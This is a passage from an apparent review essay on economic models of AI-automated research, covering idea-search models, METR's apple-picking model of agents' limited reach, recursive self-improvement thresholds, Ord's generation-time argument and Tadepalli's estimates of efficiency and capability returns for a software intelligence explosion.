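With σ = 0.1, growth first slows, as it would with ordinary fishing-out. Fitting Jones's law to the first two rows would give a β of about 0.2 and a forecast of 3.8% growth at 10,000 ideas, where the true rate is 102%. With any constant σ above zero, A reaches infinity at a finite date, even if the number of researchers never increases.

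Agrawal and colleagues assume that σ falls towards zero as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology. AI that raises σ would then speed up growth for a while without changing the long-run rate. The essay supports their assumption with a calculation that just 266 ideas form about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

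A model can find good combinations without trying them all, but only if the good ones have something in common that it can learn. The number of combinations is weak evidence of whether they do. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate σ, so its main forecast, a temporary boost, follows from an assumption about how σ changes.

AI can also raise φ by helping researchers find and use existing knowledge, and this effect is permanent. If λ = 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%. An AI system that could use everything ever discovered would have φ = 1, and therefore β = 0. Ideas would no longer get harder to find, and the condition for a software intelligence explosion, λ > β, would hold. This conclusion is too strong if good ideas themselves run out, because when σ is near zero in the model, fishing-out comes entirely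 from researchers' limited knowledge.

In an extension, researchers form teams and pool what they know. With σ = 0.1, two researchers who each know ten ideas the other doesn't make 10 discoveries apiece working alone and 30 in total as a team. Copies of one AI system would gain nothing from teaming up because they all know the same things, so developers would need systems that know different things.

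### Distant ideas and short monopolies

Even if AI can find new fields, firms may prefer to work on old ones. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, place ideas in a network in which distance measures how different two ideas are. Their example of a distant combination is the software that sharpened the blurred images of the Hubble Space Telescope, which doctors later adopted. Distant combinations fail more often but are worth more when they succeed, so each firm picks the distance with the best expected payoff. In the basic model, this distance is proportional to the power of AI in research,

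P = m^a × α^k × (1 − α)^(1 − k)

where m is the productivity of AI, α is the share of research tasks it does, and a and k are constants between 0 and 1. More productive AI leads firms to try more distant combinations. A larger share of tasks for AI does so only up to α = k. With k = 0.7 and m held at 1, P is 0.19 when AI does 10% of the tasks, 0.54 at 70%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.25 at 99%. At full automation it is zero. Firms then attempt no new combinations at all, and knowledge stops growing.

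Bazzichi and colleagues justify the decline with two effects. AI works best in fields that already have plenty of data, and firms that use similar AI tools get similar suggestions. Both effects are plausible, but neither implies that originality falls to zero under full automation. The zero comes from the factor (1 − α), which makes human work indispensable by assumption. P is also zero when α = 0, which would mean that researchers never combined anything before AI. The formula may describe intermediate shares reasonably well, but its prediction for full automation has no more support than its prediction for the time before AI.

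The larger version of the model puts these firms on a quality ladder, where a rival can end each monopoly. If the interest rate is 5% and a firm faces a 10% yearly risk of displacement, its monopoly is worth 6.7 years of profit. If AI makes rivals four times as fast, that falls to 2.2 years. Bazzichi and colleagues argue that shorter monopolies discourage radical innovation, so better AI has an ambiguous net effect on how distant the combinations are. In their simulations, more productive AI always leads to more distant combinations, but a falling price of AI leads to less distant ones because it attracts more firms, which shortens monopolies. Growth ends up slower than if AI had stayed expensive.

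This result depends on the model's assumption that a radical innovation makes follow-up innovations easier for everyone, so the radical innovator speeds up its own displacement. Shorter monopolies alone would not produce the result, because they cut the reward for incremental and radical innovations in the same proportion. A company that makes most of the follow-up innovations itself faces less risk of displacement. So whether AI developers neglect new fields would depend on how quickly their competitors can copy a breakthrough and build on it.

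## AI that can reach only the easier ideas

In most of the models so far, an AI researcher is a faster or cheaper version of a human one. If AI finds ideas at five times the human rate, it finds every kind of idea at that rate. Cunningham and Shetty of METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, dropped this assumption in April 2026. At the time, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had begun to improve algorithms that experts had worked on for years. Many observers thought that these improvements were shallow and soon stopped coming.

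Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples. A person and a robot pick from the same tree, and the robot costs less to run but can reach only the lower branches. Even if both have picked four apples, they leave the tree in different states. The robot has stripped the lower branches, so it can't take over the rest of the person's job.

### Low ideas and high ideas

In this section, an idea's depth means its height, which lies between 0 and 1. People can find ideas at any height, but agents can find only those below their reach, h. If the ideas are spread evenly, a share h starts out low (within the agents' reach) and a share 1 − h starts out high.

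Write x_H and x_A for the money spent on people and on agents, and s_H and s_A for how fast a unit of money finds the ideas that are still there. The share of ideas that remain is then

remaining = h × e^(−s_H x_H − s_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−s_H x_H)

The first term counts the low ideas, which both people and agents find, and the second counts the high ideas, which only people find. The exponentials come from random search. The fewer ideas remain, the more often a searcher finds nothing, so each unit of spending finds a constant fraction of what is left. With s_H = 1, a unit spent on people finds 63% of the remaining ideas of each kind.

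Take h = 0.5, s_H = 1 and s_A = 5. At the start, money spent on agents finds ideas at a rate of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and money spent on people finds them at a rate of 1. The agents' rate then falls quickly, because it depends only on the low ideas:

| Spent on agents | Low ideas left | High ideas left | Finding rate of agents | Finding rate of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
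| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 0.28 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

It pays to run agents until spending on them reaches about 0.28, when 0.625 of the ideas remain. After that, people find more for the same money. The general formula for the switching point is

x_A = (1/s_A) × ln( h × (s_A − s_H) / ((1 − h) × s_H) )

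which gives ln(4)/5 here. The amount people have already spent does not appear in it, because human search thins out low and high ideas equally. Agents are worth starting at all only if h × s_A exceeds s_H. With a reach of 0.5, they have to be more than twice as cheap as people.

Extending the agents' reach can move the switch further than making them cheaper can. If agents cost a tenth as much, so that s_A = 50, the switch comes when 0.51 of the ideas remain instead of 0.625, and no price cut can bring this fraction below 0.5. Raising the reach from 0.5 to 0.7 at the original price lowers it to 0.375.

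### Two trees with the same number of apples

People working alone also leave 0.625 of the ideas unfound, after 0.47 units of effort. But they leave 0.3125 low and 0.3125 high, whereas the agents leave 0.125 low and 0.5 high. Since agents can reach only the low ideas, a new agent could still find up to 0.3125 after people have worked alone, but no more than 0.125 after other agents have.

This is Cunningham and Shetty's main objection to models with one state variable, which don't distinguish a shallow contribution to knowledge from a deep one. They sort these models into two groups. In one, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the other, AI has already matched human researchers, and further progress makes it cheaper to run more copies. Both predict that better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty think neither group fits agents that contribute to research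 on their own but don't replace people. They raise the same point against a 2025 forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors. That model describes the research taste of people and AI systems, but its only state variable is software efficiency.

In the example, a forecaster with a one-number model might observe that agents find ideas 2.5 times as fast as people for the same money, and so count each unit spent on agents as 2.5 units of human research. The forecaster would then predict that 8% of the ideas remain after one unit is spent on agents, when 50% actually remain.

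As in the two-field example, data from before automation would not reveal the error, because human progress depends on how many ideas remain, not on their height. To learn how many low ideas are left, someone would have to classify the discoveries by height.

### One jump per generation

A new agent produces a burst of progress, after which developers go back to paying people. People again find 63% of the remaining ideas for each unit of money spent. On a logarithmic scale, the curve of remaining ideas shifts down and continues with its old slope. The only benefit is that the agents saved 0.19 units of money, since they cost 0.28 units and people would have needed 0.47 to make the same progress.

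The first run of an agent costs 0.28 and finds 0.375 of all ideas. A second run of the same agent costs the same but finds 0.094, less than the 0.15 people would find for that money. As people keep working, low ideas stay at 20% of the total, so the old agent never becomes worth running again.

The next jump comes with a better model. Suppose its reach is 0.7 and its cost is unchanged, so the ideas between 0.5 and 0.7 can now be found. With 0.625 of all ideas left, it is worth running the new agents until 0.375 remain, a cut of 40%. As long as the cost stays the same and each new generation is worth running, the remaining ideas fall by the same proportion as the unreachable share 1 − h, which here fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The agents' cost affects the size of the first jump, but it affects later jumps only if it changes.

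If jumps come often enough, they look like a permanent acceleration. Suppose people spend 0.5 units a year, and each year's model cuts the unreachable share by 40%, so that reach goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.82 and 0.89. Progress on a logarithmic scale then runs at twice the human pace. This would look the same as an AI that doubles everyone's productivity until new models stopped coming, when progress would fall back to the human pace.

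The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect from uneven progress on two algorithms can also end when an algorithm reaches its maximum efficiency. If a kernel, a small piece of heavily used code, already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. A more capable model can restart progress that stopped because the remaining ideas were too hard for the previous model, but it can't improve an algorithm beyond its maximum efficiency.

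### Measuring an agent against people

METR (2026) uses the point where the two curves cross to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents alone and people alone would achieve the same improvement. In the example it is about 0.66. Agents achieve more than people below that budget and less above it.

An agent's horizon on a problem depends on whether humans or agents have already worked on it. Earlier human work leaves the horizon at 0.66 because it doesn't change the mix of low and high ideas. Once agents have run up to the switching point, another copy has a horizon of zero. Testing an agent on a problem that agents have already improved therefore makes it look weaker than it is. METR uses the model to interpret such measurements and adds that the model "need not be taken literally".

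Cunningham and Shetty's own estimate is very loose. In one place they equate the agents of March 2026 with about a week of professional work, and in another with about a month. Either way, two such agents together would not equal two weeks or two months of work.

The model also complicates claims about how much of a company's progress comes from AI. Suppose a developer spends 0.28 on agents and 1 on people. The agents alone would find 37.5% of all ideas, and the people alone would find 63%. These add up to 101%, but together they find only 77%, because some of the ideas they would find alone are the same.

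### Inside Jones's law

Jones's law says that knowledge grows without limit, while the tree has a fixed number of apples. Cunningham and Shetty reconcile the two by letting A grow faster as the tree empties:

A = [ln(1/remaining)]^(1/β)

If only people search, ln(1/remaining) equals s_H × x_H, so A^β is proportional to cumulative research. This is Jones's law with λ = 1 (starting from a small A). Adding agents gives

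A^β = s_H × x_H + ln( 1 / (1 − h + h × e^(−s_A x_A)) )

Human research can increase the first term without limit. The second term can't exceed ln(1/(1 − h)), which is 0.69 when the reach h is 0.5. Agents with a given reach can therefore contribute no more than a fixed amount of human research would, however much money is spent on them.

Suppose β = 0.5 and people have done 10 units of research, so that A = 100. Running the agents up to the switching point would raise A to 110, and running them forever would raise it to 114. Doubling the human research to 20 units would raise it to 400. The elasticity of A with respect to human research is constant (each doubling raises A by the same factor), while its elasticity with respect to agent research falls towards zero as the agents do more.

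Under the same formula, the limit on AI's contribution rises slowly as its reach approaches 1. With a reach of 0.9, AI can contribute the equivalent of at most 2.3 units of human research. The limit is 4.6 units at a reach of 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. It disappears only at h = 1, where the second term becomes s_A × x_A, as in a standard model where agents can do everything people can. The change is this abrupt because people and agents in the model never divide the work between them.

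### Agents that raise their own reach

So far we have taken reach as given. But in AI research, the ideas that agents find improve the next generation of agents. Cunningham and Shetty represent this as a robot that eats the apples and grows taller.

The recursive version proceeds in generations of agents and assumes that each generation finds every idea within its reach. Two numbers are then again enough, the agents' reach h and the share m of the ideas above h that people have found. Without this assumption, the modeller would need to know how many ideas each generation had missed at each height. People's reach is always 1, and agents may eventually exceed it.

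Write F(h) for the number of ideas below height h. The number found so far is

a = F(h) + m × (F(1) − F(h)) as long as h is below 1, and a = F(h) after that

and the reach of the next generation is

next h = b × (a − a₀)

where a₀ is the number of ideas it takes to build the first useful agent, and b is the gain in reach per further idea.

According to Cunningham and Shetty, progress sustains itself if b times the density of ideas at the agents' current reach exceeds 1. This means that the new ideas a slightly better agent finds must improve the next agent by more than the original improvement. Cunningham and Shetty also express the condition in terms of time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that agents can do. Growth explodes if each doubling of the horizon improves the agents' research enough to more than double the next generation's horizon.

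But their own equation implies a stricter condition below human reach. When h rises a little, the agents get to a new layer of ideas, and people have already found a share m of them. Only the rest are new, so the condition becomes

density × b × (1 − m) > 1

The simpler condition holds above human reach, where people have found nothing.

The difference matters in an example with a density of 1 at every height, m = 0.5, a₀ = 0.4 and a starting reach of 0.2. Below human reach, the next h is b × (0.1 + 0.5h).

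| Generation | Reach with b = 1.5 | Reach with b = 1.8 | Reach with b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.69 | 414 |

With b = 1.5, density times b is above 1, so the simpler condition predicts self-sustaining progress. But each gain in reach is 75% of the previous one, and reach stalls at 0.6. With b = 2.5, each gain is 1.25 times the previous one, and the agents pass human reach in three generations. After that, each gain is 2.5 times the previous one.

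The case b = 1.8 is the hardest for forecasters. Each gain is 90% of the one before, so for seven generations progress seems to be dying out. Then the agents pass human reach, no longer find ideas that people already had, and each gain becomes 1.8 times the last. This happens if b × (1 − a₀), the reach of agents built after every idea within human reach has been found, exceeds 1, which here requires b above 1.67. With b = 1.5 it is 0.9, so the agents would not pass human reach even if people eventually found every idea they could.

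The factor by which one generation's gain carries over to the next is like the reproduction number of an epidemic. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines such a number for AI research by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. Its model shows that AI can pass this threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without passing it. In the apple-picking example with b = 1.8, the number stays at 0.9 until AI matches human reach, then jumps to 1.8. Experiments with agents that can't yet find everything people can find would therefore show diminishing returns, but not what happens after that point.

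The jump is so sharp because of two untested assumptions. The first is that human ability ends at exactly the same height for every idea, and the second is that ideas are as dense above that height as below it. If ideas became scarce above that height, the agents would pass people and then stall.

### Where the ideas are, and who found them first

How ideas are spread over heights can matter as much as b. With b = 2.5 and the other numbers unchanged, an even spread takes the agents past human reach. If only 15% of the ideas within human reach lie in the lower half of that range, the agents instead stall at a reach of 0.4. If 85% do, they pass human reach in two generations.

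Cunningham and Shetty expect the parts of AI development to differ in this way. They picture pre-training, the long initial training run, as top-heavy. Testing whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and money, so choosing what to try may require careful human thought. They picture elicitation as bottom-heavy. It means getting better results from a finished model, for instance through better instructions or software tools, and agents can try many variations cheaply. They call both pictures very heuristic and don't have numbers for either.

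Human work also affects whether a takeoff starts at all. In the earlier example with the even spread and b = 2.5, people had found half of the ideas above the agents' reach. If they have found only 30%, agents with a reach of 0.4 still pass people, in five generations. But agents with a reach of 0.3 would produce a worse successor, with a reach of 0.275, so their developer would have to wait until people had found more ideas. If people raised their share to half, the same agents would produce a successor with a reach of 0.625. Jones's law with constant exponents has no such threshold, because progress that accelerates at one level of A accelerates at every level.

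### How long a generation takes

Each step in the recursive model is one generation, not a fixed number of months. If each generation takes six months, then even with b = 2.5, reach above the human level grows only about 2.5-fold every six months. This growth is exponential, so reach does not become infinite in a finite time.

Ord proved a general version of this. He calls the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build the generation time. If it stays constant, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much progress each round brings, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. For example, under dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one unit of time if it starts at 1. When the same rule is applied in rounds of one unit each, growth is roughly double-exponential, with A reaching 2 after the first round, then 6, 42, 1,806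 and about 3.3 million.

For A to become infinite at a finite date, the generation times must shrink quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total (Ord's "Zeno condition"), and A must grow without limit from round to round (the "boundlessness condition"). Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for missing the other.

Suppose round n takes 12/n months, so the first round takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 4. Ten rounds take about 35 months and a thousand take about 90, and the total grows without limit. So A stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by a huge factor. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 24 months, and A becomes infinite even if each round adds only 1.

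The standard model's shrinking doubling times therefore show that growth is faster than exponential, but the generation time is needed to tell whether growth could reach infinity. If each generation is many times better than the last, several doublings fit into one generation, so the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays constant.

Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum, which would cap the growth rate. The generation time depends on the kind of improvement. By his account, a better way to make chips may take decades to develop, a better pre-training method takes months, and a better scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools) takes seconds. The short loops involve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so in apple-picking terms they have few ideas to find, and the slower loops have more. An agent that keeps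 redesigning its own scaffold, for example, would probably soon run out of improvements unless the model inside it changed too.

Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from automatically checked answers. He also warns against being reassured just because progress would not become infinite. If AI made research only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would still take a year.

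### What the simple tree leaves out

Cunningham and Shetty present the recursive version as a proof of concept and name several things their model omits, three of which could overturn its main predictions.

In the model, people search at random across all heights. Real researchers direct their attention, and Cunningham and Shetty leave open whether that would change much. A small extension suggests that it would. Suppose that, in the first example, people know which ideas are beyond the agents and search only the upper half. The same money then finds those ideas twice as fast, because it covers half the ground. The best plan is now to run only agents until the low ideas left are 0.2 of the original total, and then to use both, with about 71% of the money going to people and 29% to agents. In that second phase, each unit of money finds 76% of the remaining ideas instead of 63%, a 43% faster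 pace on a logarithmic scale, and this continues for as long as the division of labour does. If the agents cost almost nothing, the pace would double. The one-time jump becomes a permanent acceleration, as in the models that Cunningham and Shetty set out to replace.

The need for computing power has the opposite effect, because an idea needs testing whoever proposes it. In the first example, an equal amount of search costs 1 with people and 0.2 with agents. If experiments add 0.7 to both, the costs become 1.7 and 0.9. Agents then cost more than half as much as people, so with a reach of 0.5 they aren't worth running. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore keep agents out of research they are able to do, though it would matter less where tests are nearly free.

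The model also assumes a fixed stock of ideas, although in practice a human discovery can open up new ones. A new kind of training algorithm, for example, has many settings to tune, which agents are good at. Suppose that, in the tree that the agents left with 0.125 low ideas and 0.5 high ones, every two high ideas that people find add one new low idea. Once people have found half of the remaining ideas of each kind, there are 0.19 low ideas and 0.25 high ones. The share of low ideas has risen from 20% to 43%, so the same agent is worth running again. It would then keep contributing as people make progress, instead of contributing only once. In Growiec and Schumacher's model, radical innovations similarly create the opportunities that incremental ones use up.

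Cunningham and Shetty also leave out AI that helps people work faster. They expect AI that replaces people to matter more in the long run but aren't sure which effect is larger now. They conjecture that agents are good at climbing nearby hills and worse at finding distant ones on the bumpy landscape that the tree simplifies. The paper quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes AI tools as machines that jump higher than any person but either clear a wall or fail, without leaving partial progress that others can build on. The tree has no partial progress either, since people and agents either find an idea or don't.

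AI's reach has grown since the model appeared. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, among the results AI helped to find, and cites Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis. It finds no clear acceleration in public records of algorithm improvements, though companies may be keeping their improvements secret. The value for AI's reach may differ between mathematics and AI research.

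It's also unknown whether self-improvement would stall in the way the model allows. In another note, METR (2026) discusses reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including AI abilities that help with only some algorithms. METR doesn't consider the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A more basic weakness is that an idea counts as low in the model if agents can find it. This makes it easy to explain why an agent stopped making progress, but hard to predict when the next one will. The model also ranks all ideas in a single order, so a better agent can find everything a worse one can and, until it surpasses people, nothing that they can't. Real abilities are more uneven, and an agent may find an idea that people would have missed but fail to find one they consider easy. Forecasting with the model would require a measure of difficulty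 that doesn't depend on the agents, such as the time a task takes a skilled person.

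## Which tasks AI can do and how cheaply it does them

In the apple-picking model, agents can't find ideas that are too high for them, however little the agents cost to run. Most takeoff models have no such limit because they add all researchers into one input, so enough weak researchers can equal any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that if research input is a single number, some number of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same reasoning applies to copies of a weak AI system.

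In some kinds of work, more workers can make up for less skill. A hundred slow programmers may convert an old program to a new language as fast as twenty quick ones, and a thousand poor guesses can be as useful as one good one if testing a guess takes almost no effort. But someone also has to decide which large experiment deserves a month of computing time. If none of the workers can judge that, adding a thousand equally skilled ones won't help.

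### Two ceilings on research

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that people can do all of them. AI can do a share α of the tasks, called its capability. Its efficiency is the amount of work it gets out of a unit of computing power on those tasks. Efficiency times the fixed stock of chips gives the supply of AI labour, X, measured in human researchers. Capability rises only when AI can do a task it couldn't do before. The model treats doing a task better as interchangeable with doing it using less computing power, so an AI system that starts writing better code with the same computing power becomes more efficient.

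The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one only partly makes up for neglect of another. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how far it can. At σ = 0, the most neglected task sets the pace. From σ = 1 upwards, enough work on some tasks can make up for almost any shortage on the others. Tadepalli assumes a value in between. With σ = 0.5, total research R is the harmonic mean of the work on each task. If AI does its share α and L people do the rest, each AI task gets X/α and each human task gets L/(1 − α), so

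R = 1 / [α²/X + (1 − α)²/L]

If this would leave the automated tasks with less work than the others, people help out with them, and R is simply L + X. With 100 human researchers, total research is:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 100 | AI labour of 1,000 | AI labour of 10,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 364 | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 200 | 1,099 | 5,525 | 10,000 |
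| 99% | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1 million |

In the first row, a hundredfold rise in efficiency less than doubles research, because people still do half of the tasks and those tasks limit the total. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In the first column, greater capability adds nothing, because it only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Research therefore can't exceed either the total labour, L + X, or the amount possible with unlimited AI labour, L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

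Both ceilings rise with the knowledge stock A, according to

1 − α = A^(−μ) and X = c × A^η

A 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% and adds η% to AI labour. For large A, the two ceilings are proportional to A^η and A^(μ/(1 − σ)), and R follows whichever grows more slowly. By Jones's law, the growth rate of A is δ × R^λ × A^(−β). It keeps rising only if λ times the smaller exponent exceeds β. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires

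r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the standard r applied to the cost of running AI, meaning the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling imposed by human tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In the long run only the smaller of the two matters, so with an r_E of 0.8, progress eventually slows at the same rate whether r_C is 1.5 or 15.

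Progress can still accelerate for a long time at first when one condition isn't met. Suppose λ = 1, β = σ = 0.5, η = 0.2 and μ = 1, so r_E = 0.4 and r_C = 4. A company has 100 researchers and enough chips to supply the labour of 10,000, but at first its AI can't do any of the tasks.

| A | Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Total research | Growth rate of A (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
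| 1 | 0% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | 13,200 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 94% | 17,400 | 11,200 | 28 |
| 64 | 98.4% | 23,000 | 22,400 | 28 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 30,300 | 30,400 | 19 |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 40,000 | 40,100 | 13 |

Early on, AI labour is so plentiful that every newly automated task speeds up research. Once AI can do nearly everything, the amount of AI labour determines how fast research goes, and the growth rate falls by about a fifth each time A doubles. A forecaster who looked only at the growth rate up to A = 16 would see a strong acceleration and no sign that it was about to end.

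### Two margins, one stock

The model has one state variable, A, because capability and efficiency both depend on A alone. Two companies with the same A, staff and chips therefore always have the same share of automated tasks and the same AI labour.

That rules out some plausible situations. Suppose two companies have 100 researchers each. One has AI that can do half of the tasks and supplies the labour of 1,000 people. The other has AI that can do 90% of the tasks but costs so much to run that it supplies the labour of only 264 people. Both companies do the same amount of research, 364 by the formula above. If both double their AI's efficiency, research rises by 5% at the first company and by 73% at the second. To predict this, a forecaster would need to know both what share of tasks each AI can do and how efficiently it does them. In Tadepalli's model the two companies can't coexist, because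 the company whose AI can do more tasks must have a higher A, and therefore more efficient AI too.

A company in the model can't respond to a bottleneck either. If the cost of running AI held back research, managers would presumably move people from extending its abilities to making it cheaper. The efficiency returns would then be higher than past data suggest, and the capability returns lower. The model also can't reproduce the main result of the apple-picking model, that discoveries by AI leave behind a different mix of ideas from discoveries by people, because a unit of research adds equally to A whether AI or people do it.

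This affects the advice Tadepalli gives to governments that want to slow AI down. By the central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion, however fast capability improves. But this assumes developers wouldn't respond by moving more research to efficiency.

### From time horizons to a share of tasks

To estimate capability, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, but no public list of those tasks exists. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. On METR's suite of 228 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning, the longest time horizon of any model doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Tadepalli uses the faster rate and treats the horizon as AI's reach,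 h, assuming that AI can do every task up to that length and none beyond it.

Tadepalli next estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, assuming that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T follows a Pareto tail, proportional to T^(−k). Human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks give a k of 1.31, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the hours in this sample, so a 4-hour horizon leaves 74% of the work to people. On the fitted curve, that share falls to 30% at 8 hours and 12% at 16 hours.

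The fit includes only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour, k drops to 0.52, and each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related doubt about the horizons themselves. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but its suite has few very long tasks, and their human completion times are more often estimated than measured. On Tadepalli's curve, a 12-hour horizon would mean that AI can do about 82% of the work. That figure is more plausible for METR's tasks, which have a clear scope and automatic scoring, than for research as a whole. The calibration uses only the rate of change, but this rate comes from the same tasks.

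Part of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if computing power were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. The capability returns are then

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Here 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the horizon and 0.86 that of research staff at the leading companies (both continuous rates). The 0.61 is σ, which Tadepalli takes from a model of the whole economy because nobody has measured it for research tasks.

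### A narrow margin on efficiency

The efficiency returns, r_E, are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when 2 times would be enough to keep growth from slowing. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates of yearly efficiency growth. Half of the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17, based on the fall in computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The other three estimates are for training, and they are 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 when counting only gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. The first estimate alone would imply an r_E of 1.36, and the last would imply 0.1.

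The last estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Gains of this scale-dependent kind might end once computing power stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so capabilities stagnate on fixed hardware. More hopefully, they suggest that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing, and might look for other kinds if computing power were fixed.

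The choice of research input matters about as much. Using the growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, about 23% a year, would raise r_E above 4. Counting computing power for experiments as an input would lower it to 0.8.

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence:

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
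|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli does not regard this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are judgements about noisy data. In another 37% of the draws, only the capability condition holds. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw leads to an explosion, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

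The capability condition is more robust. The capability returns are 1.35 with σ at its lowest value, 0, and 1.37 with k at its lowest value. They fall below 1, to 0.53, only when both are that low. These figures still depend on using the time horizon to measure which research tasks AI can do.

Tadepalli compares the efficiency returns with earlier estimates of r. The estimate for chess comes from Ege Erdil and co-authors, and the estimates for language models and image recognition come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

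| Estimate of r | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Any of the values above 1 would be enough for an explosion in a one-number model, but each satisfies only one of the two conditions in Tadepalli's model, so the same evidence supports an explosion less strongly there.

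Tadepalli names further limits of the model. If AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model would count it only as more efficient. The model also always leaves some tasks to people, so it doesn't describe fully automated research. Its largest omission is the computing power that experiments use.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

If research needs large experiments and their number is fixed, progress would slow down even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how far researchers can substitute for computing power. It uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

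The method uses the large fall in the price of computing power relative to researchers' wages over this period. If computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have moved strongly towards computing power. Whitfill and Wu find an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so a 1% fall in the relative price of computing power was associated with about 2.6% more of it per researcher. An elasticity above 1 means that AI labour could largely make up for a fixed stock of chips.

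Their other specification measures experiments close in size to the best current models, instead of raw computing power. Each such experiment needs more chips as models grow, so its price has risen faster than wages. This specification gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would then require a negative β.

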